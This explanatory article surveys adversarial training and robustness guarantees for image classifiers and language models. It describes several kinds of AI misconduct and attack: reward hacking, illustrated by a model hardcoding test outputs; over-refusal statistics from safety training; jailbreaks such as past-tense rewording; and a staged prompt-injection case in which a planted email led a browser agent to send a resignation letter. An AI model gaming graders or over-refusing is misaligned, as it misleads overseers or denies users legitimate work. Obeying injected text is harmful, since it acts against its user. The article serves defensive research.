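# Adversarial training against known exploits and its limits

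## How adversarial training works and what "verified safe" can mean

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models behave well on inputs chosen to make them fail. A developer searches for such inputs, pairs them with the correct behaviour, and trains the model on the pairs. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues and lists it among the few classes of defence that have proved resilient. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, which could mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Developers now also use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on agents, which are language models that can act, such as by reading email, browsing the web or running code.

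An adversarially trained model usually resists the attacks in its training data. It is harder to say how well it resists other attacks, and the answer depends on who is attacking and how the model was tested.

### Exploits, attackers and success rates

An exploit is an input or a flaw in a task environment that makes a model behave unsafely or lets it earn reward without doing its task.

A jailbreak is an exploit in which a user's prompt gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name, but gives the name when a customer asks for a reading-group handout on the last chapter. Real jailbreaks can be about as simple. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points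 out that a model may refuse a complex, machine-optimised attack but comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as a web page or a message. The victim is usually the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a staged case involving the agent in the company's web browser. A planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

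Jailbreaks and injections call for different defences. Against a jailbreak, the model only has to refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against injections, notes that an agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the legitimate data around it to complete the user's task.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. For example, if a grader checks a sorting program on the same five lists every time, a model can write a program that stores the five sorted lists and prints the right one, which passes every test even though it cannot sort. A model can discover how to exploit the predictable tests during ordinary training, without any attacker.

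Any claim to have stopped attacks also needs a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, control and spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. If a developer claims only that a model "resists attacks", a critic can refute the claim by editing the model's weights, and the developer can dismiss any other successful attack as out of scope. He et al. describe their threat model in some detail. Their attacker can plant text in what the agent reads, knows how the defence works, and can query the agent repeatedly and watch what it does. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the model's weights or the software around it.

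The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which it works. These two shares can differ greatly. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, independently each time, its rate per attempt is 10 per cent, but with twenty attempts at each task its rate per task is about 88 per cent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies this aggregation of single attempts into one figure as a common reason why published rates cannot be compared. The figure also depends on which harmful requests the testers started from and on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the general rule that attack success rates "are meaningful only under a defined threat model".

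### The training loop

The loop begins with red-teaming, a search for exploits on the developer's behalf. Doing this by hand is slow, and developers increasingly use a second language model instead. In the set-up that He and colleagues study, the attacking model writes a group of candidate injections for a given malicious task. The software places each candidate in a simulated agent's data and runs the agent. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the planted task and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write text like the candidates that scored above their group's average. OpenAI's automated attacker can also try a draft in a simulator, see the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before settling on an attack.

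Each suspected exploit then needs confirming. For an agent, the test can be mechanical, such as checking whether money left an account. A jailbreak is harder to confirm because a judge has to read the response and decide whether it contains what the model should have withheld. Chouldechova and colleagues call the judge an often "highly imperfect" stand-in for the standard the developer cares about. Mistakes at this step distort the measured success rate and put the wrong examples into the training set.

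Next the developer has to specify the correct behaviour, either by writing it down or by rewarding it. To write it down, He and colleagues record what the agent does on a task with no injection present, then train it to take the same actions when the injection is there. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task itself and receives a score. Their score is

$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}} \cdot (1 - \Phi_{\text{attack}})$$

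where $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The product is 1 only when the agent did its job and ignored the injection. An agent that stops in alarm gets nothing, the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

The next step is retraining, with ordinary tasks mixed in. Without them, a model can easily avoid every attack by refusing anything that looks odd. Such over-refusal is a common side effect of safety training, and mixing in ordinary tasks reduces it but doesn't always prevent it. He and colleagues included ordinary tasks when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of harmless tasks it completed still fell from about 62 per cent to 49 per cent when they trained it on written-down actions, and to 55 per cent when they used reinforcement learning on the same collection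 of attacks. Hu and colleagues use a related safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's answers to ordinary prompts drift from those it gave before training.

The developer then searches for exploits again. The retrained model blocks many of the old ones, so the developer has to look elsewhere, and uses any new exploits in the next round of training. OpenAI describes its own process as a continuing cycle of this kind that prioritizes attacks that currently succeed.

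Not all projects called adversarial training run the whole loop. Some train on a fixed collection of attacks, which takes few resources but doesn't adapt as the model changes. He and colleagues cite StruQ and SecAlign, two earlier defences against prompt injection whose training attacks came from templates or human designers. The classic method for image classifiers instead generates new attacks against the current model throughout training, which NIST notes is resource-intensive. He and colleagues' own pipeline falls between these approaches. Its attacking model actively searches for attacks, but only against the original agent, before any hardening, so none of the attacks in the collection were developed in response to the defence.

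### The min-max objective

The mathematical form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a contest between an attacker and a trainer. The attacker's half is a maximum:

$$W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The trainer's half is a minimum, taken over the average of the attacker's results:

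$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ W_{\theta}(x,y) \big]$$

The input is $x$, say a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is often the set of changes that alter no pixel by more than some small amount. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on the altered input $x+\delta$, given its weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner maximum, $W$, is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one example. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst case over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data the model will meet. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this average as small as possible.

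In practice, training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. For each training image, the attack repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returning the image to the allowed set whenever it leaves. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered image with its correct label. This is a faster version of the loop in the previous section, with a search for failures inside every training step.

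The formula is appealing because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model, including changes no researcher has thought of. But the guarantee depends on three things that real training only approximates.

One problem is that the inner search may miss the worst case. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and a method that climbs from wherever it starts may stop on a low one. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, stresses that gradient methods, which follow the slope, are not guaranteed to find the worst case or even come near it. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker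 who relies on gradients will not do much better than their search did. This is encouraging, but the conjecture covers only that family of attackers, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

The second is the set $\mathcal{S}$. A model trained against small pixel changes has no guarantee about a rotated image, since a rotation lies outside the set. The problem is worse for language, which has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, because adding a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Hu and colleagues, like several groups before them, apply $\delta$ to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The inner search looks for the shift that most raises the probability of a harmful answer relative to a refusal, and training then lowers that probability.

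The third is the data. The trainer cannot average over $\mathcal{D}$ itself, so they average over a finite sample and hope that it is representative. Hu and colleagues argue that current methods for language models fall short here. A past-tense request is an ordinary sentence that nobody optimised, and it succeeds because nothing in the training set resembled it. They think a stronger search around each training prompt would not help much if the prompts cover too little of the language.

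### Static, adaptive and held-out attacks

To find out how well the training worked, a developer has to choose attacks to test with, and the choice can decide the result. These may be static attacks, written in advance without feedback from the model under test, or adaptive attacks, designed or revised to beat the particular defence. As He and colleagues point out, some researchers use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, while others mean that the attacker keeps querying the model and improving the attack, though a determined attacker may well do both.

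A held-out attack is a kind of attack left out of training and used only for testing. It can be static or adaptive. He and colleagues tested their trained agents on 40 pairs of a user task and a malicious task, using three held-out attacks. One was static and imitated the formatting that separates turns in a conversation. The other two were adaptive and could make roughly 250 attempts at each pair. The static attack was a far easier test because it could not change in response to failure.

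According to NIST, incentives also weaken testing, because the researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and a serious attempt to break it takes time. Many defences have therefore looked very strong when published but soon failed against types of attack their designers had not foreseen.

### Three meanings of "verified safe"

A model's verified-safe region is the set of inputs or situations for which testing, statistics or proof supports the claim that the model behaves safely. These are three quite different kinds of support, and "verified safe" can refer to any of them.

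"Verified safe" most often means that testers looked for failures and found none. Strictly, this covers only the inputs they tried. NIST warns that such evaluations may miss weaknesses that people "with more time, resourcing, or luck" could find, and that the results reflect the time of the test and may not hold against attacks invented later.

A statistical bound is a stronger claim. The tester specifies a distribution of attacks, draws from it at random and reports how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. For instance, 300 independent draws without a failure put the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend treating every attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which is meaningful only once the goals, the conditions and the standard of success have been stated. The bound holds for attacks that arrive as if drawn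 from the same distribution, but attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution.

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, no matter who chooses the input. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers, but only for small changes to the pixels. NIST reports that formal verification scales poorly to large networks, and OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

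When training with the min-max objective, the trainer knows only the largest loss that a search found, which is a test result. If the trainer knew the true inner maximum and it was small enough, that would amount to a proof for the set $\mathcal{S}$ around the examples checked.

### An example with twelve strategies

A hypothetical example shows how these meanings can differ. Suppose exactly twelve strategies can hijack a certain email agent, and each works every time before training. A red team searches for a month and finds four. The developer trains the agent on thousands of examples of those four in varied wording. After training, those four no longer work, and neither do two closely related strategies that the red team never saw. The other six still work.

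The developer then writes 300 fresh test prompts, all drawn from the four known strategies, and none succeeds. The failure rate for prompts drawn in this way is therefore very probably below 1 per cent. But an attacker who works through all twelve strategies still gets in, because the tests do not cover the six that remain. Even a correct proof that the agent resists every possible wording of the four known strategies would not cover them.

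The same agent therefore has several attack success rates. The rate is zero on the developer's test, 50 per cent for an attacker who picks one of the twelve at random and has a single attempt, and 100 per cent for an attacker who can keep trying.

The developer could have learned more by training on three of the four strategies and testing on the held-out fourth. If the fourth still worked, that would have been a clear warning that the protection does not extend far beyond the strategies used in training. A pass would have been weaker evidence of broader protection than it looks, because the same search found all four strategies and the six still open may be less familiar.

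The training did make attacks harder, though. Suppose a second round of red-teaming finds and closes three of the remaining six strategies. An attacker with a single random attempt would then succeed a quarter of the time, down from half the time after the first round and every time before training. An attacker who tries the strategies in random order, never repeating one, would need 3.25 attempts on average, up from about 1.9 after the first round and one before training. With only one strategy left open, the average would be 6.5. That is real protection against an attacker whose account the developer blocks after two failures, but an attacker with unlimited attempts is still certain to succeed until the last strategy is closed.

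Real attacks are hard to enumerate. He and colleagues observe that one injection can combine several strategies, and no developer knows how many attacks are possible. Someone who sees no successful attacks in 300 tests cannot tell from that result whether six exploits remain or none.

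## What theory says a robustness guarantee covers

In the email-agent example, the developer's 300 test prompts all came from four known strategies, while the attacker could use any of twelve. Learning theory formally defines the difference between doing well on the examples in hand and doing well on everything they represent, and it includes proofs about how far a guarantee can extend from the first to the second. Each proof rests on premises, some of which fail when someone is deliberately trying to break the model.

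### Empirical and population robust risk

The quantity that the min-max objective minimises, the average of the worst-case loss $W_{\theta}(x,y)$ over the whole distribution of inputs, is the population robust risk:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big]$$

In practice the trainer minimises the empirical robust risk, the average over a sample of $n$ examples:

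$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{\theta}(x_i,y_i)$$

The population risk can stay high even after training seems to have gone well, either because the inner search was too weak (which Hu and colleagues call the adversarial optimisation error) or because the sample covers too little of the range of possible prompts (the data distribution approximation error).

Suppose the bookshop assistant's training set contains only direct questions about the murderer. If adding a string of odd characters to one of those questions still gets the assistant to name the murderer, the search around that question was too weak. The request for a reading-group handout is a coverage failure because it is far from all the training questions.

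Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt is likely to go with a harmful response in natural language generally, and it tends to work on many models because developers train on much the same text. A model-specific prompt exploits the quirks of one model and usually fails on others. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training that reduced only one of the two errors left models open to attacks that exploit the other.

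### A bound for generated prompts

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues generate more prompts. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, so they can give it a harmful answer and have it write prompts that might have led there. Training then minimises the average worst-case loss over the generated prompts, $R_{\text{gen}}$. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the distance between this and the risk they care about:

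$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

In the proof, the population consists of prompts paired with harmful responses. The worst-case loss must stay between $-M$ and $M$, which a trainer can enforce by clipping it. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the generator's average error over harmful responses. The error for each response is the total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts that go with it and the generator's distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

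The proof uses the fact that if a quantity always lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times their total variation distance. Applying this to each harmful response and then averaging gives $2M\varepsilon$. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a risk of 0.10 on generated prompts means a risk of at most 0.20 on natural ones. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is $2M$, the full width of the range, so it provides no information.

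Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$, since measuring it would require knowing the true distribution. The theorem also concerns the generator's whole distribution and the exact inner maximum, whereas their main training runs used 16 filtered prompts for each harmful behaviour and an inner search of 20 or 40 steps. This difference matters a good deal because they put practically no limit on how far the search could shift the numbers that represent a prompt. Any prompt can be reached by shifting any other prompt of the same length, so a low exact maximum would be an extremely strong guarantee, which a search of 20 steps can't establish.

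The more serious difficulty is that the theorem averages over prompts as they occur in natural language, and an attacker doesn't have to choose prompts that way. Suppose one family of phrasings makes up a millionth of the natural prompts for each harmful response, and always beats the model. A generator that never writes anything from that family could still have an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth. The family adds at most $M/10^6$ to the population risk, so the theorem can hold even though an attacker who knows about the family succeeds every time.

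Replacing the natural distribution of prompts with the attacker's in the proof gives a bound of $2M$ times the distance between the attacker's distribution and the generator's. If the attacker uses only prompts that the generator never writes, that distance is 1, and the bound of $2M$ is too large to guarantee anything.

The theorem is more relevant to an attacker who stays close to ordinary usage. If they use no prompt more than $k$ times as often as it occurs naturally, their success rate is at most $k$ times the natural failure rate. With a natural failure rate of 0.1 per cent and $k = 50$, their success rate is at most 5 per cent. An attacker who tries common rewordings might stay within such a limit, but one who runs an optimiser almost certainly won't.

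### How much data robust learning needs

Even if the inner search is perfect and the sample is drawn from the right distribution, the sample may be too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

The main example has two classes of inputs, where each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The classes form two overlapping Gaussian clouds with opposite centres. Each coordinate of a centre is typically about 1 in size, while the noise on each coordinate can be as large as roughly $d^{1/4}$. One coordinate therefore gives very little information, but all $d$ together separate the classes well. With high probability, a simple classifier built from a single labelled example has an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

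If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to $r$, the number of examples needed for the same error rate becomes proportional to $r^2\sqrt{d}$, unless $r$ is tiny. A rough calculation explains why. A classifier that averages $n$ examples learns a weight for each coordinate, with an error of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is small, these errors make up most of the weight. The evidence from a typical input adds up to about $d$, and an attacker who shifts each coordinate against its weight can remove about $r \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ of it. The evidence exceeds the amount removed only when $n$ is greater than about $r^2\sqrt{d}$.

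For a 224-by-224 colour image, $d$ is about 150,000 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any method given fewer than $r^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, up to a constant factor, has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This holds even if the attacker uses one fixed change for each class and never adapts it to the classifier.

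The gap depends on the data, though. In a second case, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier can remove a small shift by rounding each coordinate to the nearer value, so a single training example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why adversarial training did well on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, where accuracy under attack was around 90 per cent. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 it was 47 per cent, about 50 points lower than on the training images. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, also covers later techniques for closing the gap.

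Hu and colleagues cite this result as one reason training sets for language models cover too little. That seems plausible, but it is an argument by analogy, because the proof concerns small numerical shifts in particular distributions. It does not establish how many prompts a developer would need.

### A proof for a ball around one input

A proof for a stated set of inputs avoids the sampling problem. The method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed works for large image classifiers because it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them all and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier. Its answer provably stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

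$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

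Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the network answers "dog" on at least 97.7 per cent of noisy copies and anything else on at most 2.3 per cent. These probabilities correspond to $+2$ and $-2$ standard deviations, so $R = 0.25 \times 4 = 1.0$. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. No attack within that size, regardless of who designs it, changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

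This holds because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. The attacker gains most if the network's boundary between "dog" and "not dog" is a flat surface at right angles to the direction of the move. In the example, that boundary would lie two standard deviations away, at a distance of 1.0. A move of 1.0 would put the image on the boundary and split the vote evenly, so any smaller move leaves "dog" in the majority.

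Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee robustness to any change larger than $R$, because for each such change there is some network with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer would flip. A particular network may resist much larger changes, but its vote shares do not prove it.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a wrong certificate. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and provably stable on 49 per cent of the test images. Their best classifier for a radius of 3.0 achieved this on 12 per cent, and the noise it needed reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 67 to 44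 per cent.

### Why a small ball misses a paraphrase

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise because words are discrete. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead hides a random selection of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the user's message and leaves the developer's instructions intact. The method repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The certificate is meant to cover any change to at most $R$ of the user's tokens.

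The number of changed tokens such a certificate can cover depends on how many tokens each sample keeps. Suppose the message has 20 tokens and each sample keeps 5. If the attacker changes 2 tokens, about 55 per cent of the samples contain neither of them. A model that refused on every sample before the change must still refuse on that 55 per cent, so the majority still refuse. If the attacker changes 3 tokens, only about 40 per cent of samples contain no changed token, and the guarantee no longer holds. Keeping fewer tokens helps, but a model can hardly judge a request from one word, and even with one token per sample, the unchanged samples form a majority only if the attacker has changed fewer than half the tokens.

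The condition Cheng and colleagues published is too lenient given this count. If half the samples are clean, it certifies any majority, but an attacker who controls the other half could overturn a 60 per cent vote. Their reported radii therefore need checking.

A paraphrase usually changes most of the tokens, and a translation changes nearly all of them. The formal distance that Cheng and colleagues use also compares tokens position by position, so adding one word at the start can make almost every later position count as changed. The ball contains inputs that look like the original, but the defender needs a guarantee for inputs that mean the same thing. The defender could certify a separate ball around each paraphrase, but would first have to think of the paraphrases, which is the coverage problem again.

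Some certificates for text rely on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses, came with a proof that assumed a jailbreak always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. In tests with one machine-optimised attack and one that rewords requests, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping straight to zero. The revised certificate assumes only that an attack fails with high probability once enough characters change. This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate that probability from known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for attacks that behave differently.

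### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

Most developers have no proof of either sort and rely on test results. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 attacks independently from some distribution and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.)

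That sounds reassuring until one considers an attacker who also gets 1,000 independent tries. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent per try, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

Both 95 per cent figures come from the same calculation. The bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 tries would produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. A clean run of 1,000 therefore always leaves open a failure rate at which an attacker who also makes 1,000 tries would probably succeed. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test hasn't shown that.

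An attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once only if the failure rate per try is below about 0.005 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, the developer needs about 58,000 tests without a failure, or roughly 58 clean tests for every try the attacker will get. Limiting the number of tries therefore greatly reduces the testing required. If the developer blocks an account after ten tries, fewer than 600 clean tests give the same assurance, provided the attacker can't open new accounts.

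Real attackers are also unlikely to make independent draws. They learn from refusals, and once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse and share it.

### What a certified guardrail has to assume

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of statistics to a guardrail, a separate language model that reads each input or output and decides whether to block it. The method searches for guardrail instructions that let through as much harmless traffic as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen level. It limits that share using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when the test finds some failures and reduces to the formula above when it finds none.

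The bound holds only if the test attacks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the attacks the guardrail will meet in use. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate the certificate, and that the certificate does not cover adaptive attackers. They let an attacker make up to 100 queries per example, but present this as a robustness check separate from the guarantee.

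A developer who picks the best of several candidates must also account for that choice, since one of them may have passed by luck. Suppose the developer wants to show that a guardrail misses at most 10 per cent of attacks, and accepts a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. For one set of instructions fixed in advance, 22 attacks without a miss are enough. If the developer picks the best of 20 sets, the simple correction that Jawad and colleagues use raises this to 51. Searching for better instructions in response to test results needs more elaborate protection, so one of their two methods limits how much information from the test set reaches the search.

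The same reasoning applies to adversarial training. A developer who trains a model on its failures from a test set can no longer use that set to certify the result, and needs fresh attacks to test the retrained model. The levels that Jawad and colleagues certified were also fairly modest. Their targets for missed attacks ranged from 10 to 30 per cent, which would not much hinder an attacker who can try repeatedly.

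### An impossibility argument about the model itself

Some researchers argue that no amount of training or filtering can close every hole. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the text that a model produces as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

$P_{-}$ is badly behaved, $P_{+}$ is well behaved, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The argument needs three premises. The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than zero. On a scale from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), the bad component's expected score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. And text from the two components must remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from $P_{-}$ raises the log odds in favour of $P_{-}$ by more than $\beta$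 on average. Then for any tolerance $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The prompt works as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of $P_{-}$ multiplies the odds that $P_{-}$ is the source by about $e^{\beta}$, and after enough sentences the model behaves almost exactly like $P_{-}$. For the Llama family of open models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker needs a prompt of about five sentences. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the attacker would need only about three more sentences.

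They tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat, with a copy fine-tuned to behave badly standing in for $P_{-}$. A few sentences of the copy's text shifted the original model's behaviour. The traits they tested were agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are far from the requests that developers most want models to refuse. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version before safety training, so they conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

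The theorem applies to retrained weights because $P$ is the model's distribution after training. The argument therefore still holds if adversarial training reduces $\alpha$ without bringing it to zero. The theorem also covers some measures outside the weights. Placing a fixed set of instructions before the user's prompt increases the length the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Generating $n$ responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log n/\beta$ sentences to that length. The theorem does not cover a separate filter that blocks prompts or responses, and a strict limit on prompt length could in principle prevent the attack.

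The theorem's weak point is its mixture premise, which requires more than a nonzero chance of bad behaviour. Consider a model that misbehaves in one sentence out of ten, regardless of what came before. No prompt can make it worse, though an attacker could still get a bad sentence out of it by asking repeatedly. This model doesn't fit the mixture for any positive $\alpha$, because a component that scores badly on average would keep producing long passages of mostly bad text, and the model's chance of producing such passages shrinks towards zero as they get longer. The theorem therefore assumes that a model's good behaviour eventually breaks down as bad text accumulates in the prompt. Whether adversarial training can prevent this is an empirical question that the proof does not settle.

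### An impossibility argument about filters

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a result about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. They give each prompt a score for how unsafe the model's response to it is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. The score must vary continuously, and the space of prompts must be connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, with both safe and unsafe prompts in it. They prove that a wrapper cannot then have all three of the following properties:

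- similar prompts get similar rewrites (continuity);
- safe prompts pass through unchanged;
- every prompt ends up with a score below the threshold.

For example, prompts could lie on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its score and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those very close to it, such as 0.4999 and 0.49999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt's score is not below the threshold.

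The Lean proof assistant has checked the proofs, so the doubt is about how well the premises describe real defences. Many filters are not continuous. A filter that blocks every prompt above a cut-off jumps at that point, and Bhatt and colleagues use such a jump to show that continuity is a necessary premise. Their example is a wrapper on the line that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, which is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged. In one of their tests, on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe without a defence, and a discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts far enough left none unsafe.

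The guaranteed failure may also be harmless, since it sits exactly at the threshold. A stronger version of the theorem gives a whole region of prompts that stay clearly unsafe, but only where the score rises more steeply than the wrapper can compensate for. Real prompts are also separate strings of text with nothing in between. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by fitting a continuous surface to the observed scores, but the failing point on that surface may not correspond to anything an attacker could type. Their version for finite sets of prompts avoids this problem but proves much less. It shows that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A defender who replaces attacks with harmless prompts would want this, but anyone looking for attacks in the logs would need the original prompts.

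Bhatt and colleagues state that their main results do not rule out success by training the model, changing its architecture or filtering its outputs. One of their additional theorems shows that if fine-tuning changes every prompt's score by no more than a fixed amount, a prompt that was above the threshold by more than that amount remains unsafe. But adversarial training is meant to change the scores of attacks by a large amount, and the theorem does not limit how large that change can be.

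## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers first tested how much adversarial training changes a model's behaviour, and on which inputs, in image classifiers. They chose these because the allowed changes to an image are easy to define and wrong labels are easy to count. Later experiments used programs that play the board game Go far better than any human.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

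Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, an attacker who changes one pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes the total by about 0.025. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25, each in the direction that pushes the total toward a wrong answer, changes it by 19.6.

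Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes a single move:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an MNIST network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered images. After adversarial training, the error rate on such images was 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent, so the benefit came from searching for harmful changes and not just from varying the images.

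The test images in that experiment came from the same one-step method as the training images. Mądry and colleagues used a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which is harder to resist because it recalculates the gradient after every small step. The gradient at the original image is reliable only close to that image, so a single large step can miss errors that several small steps would find.

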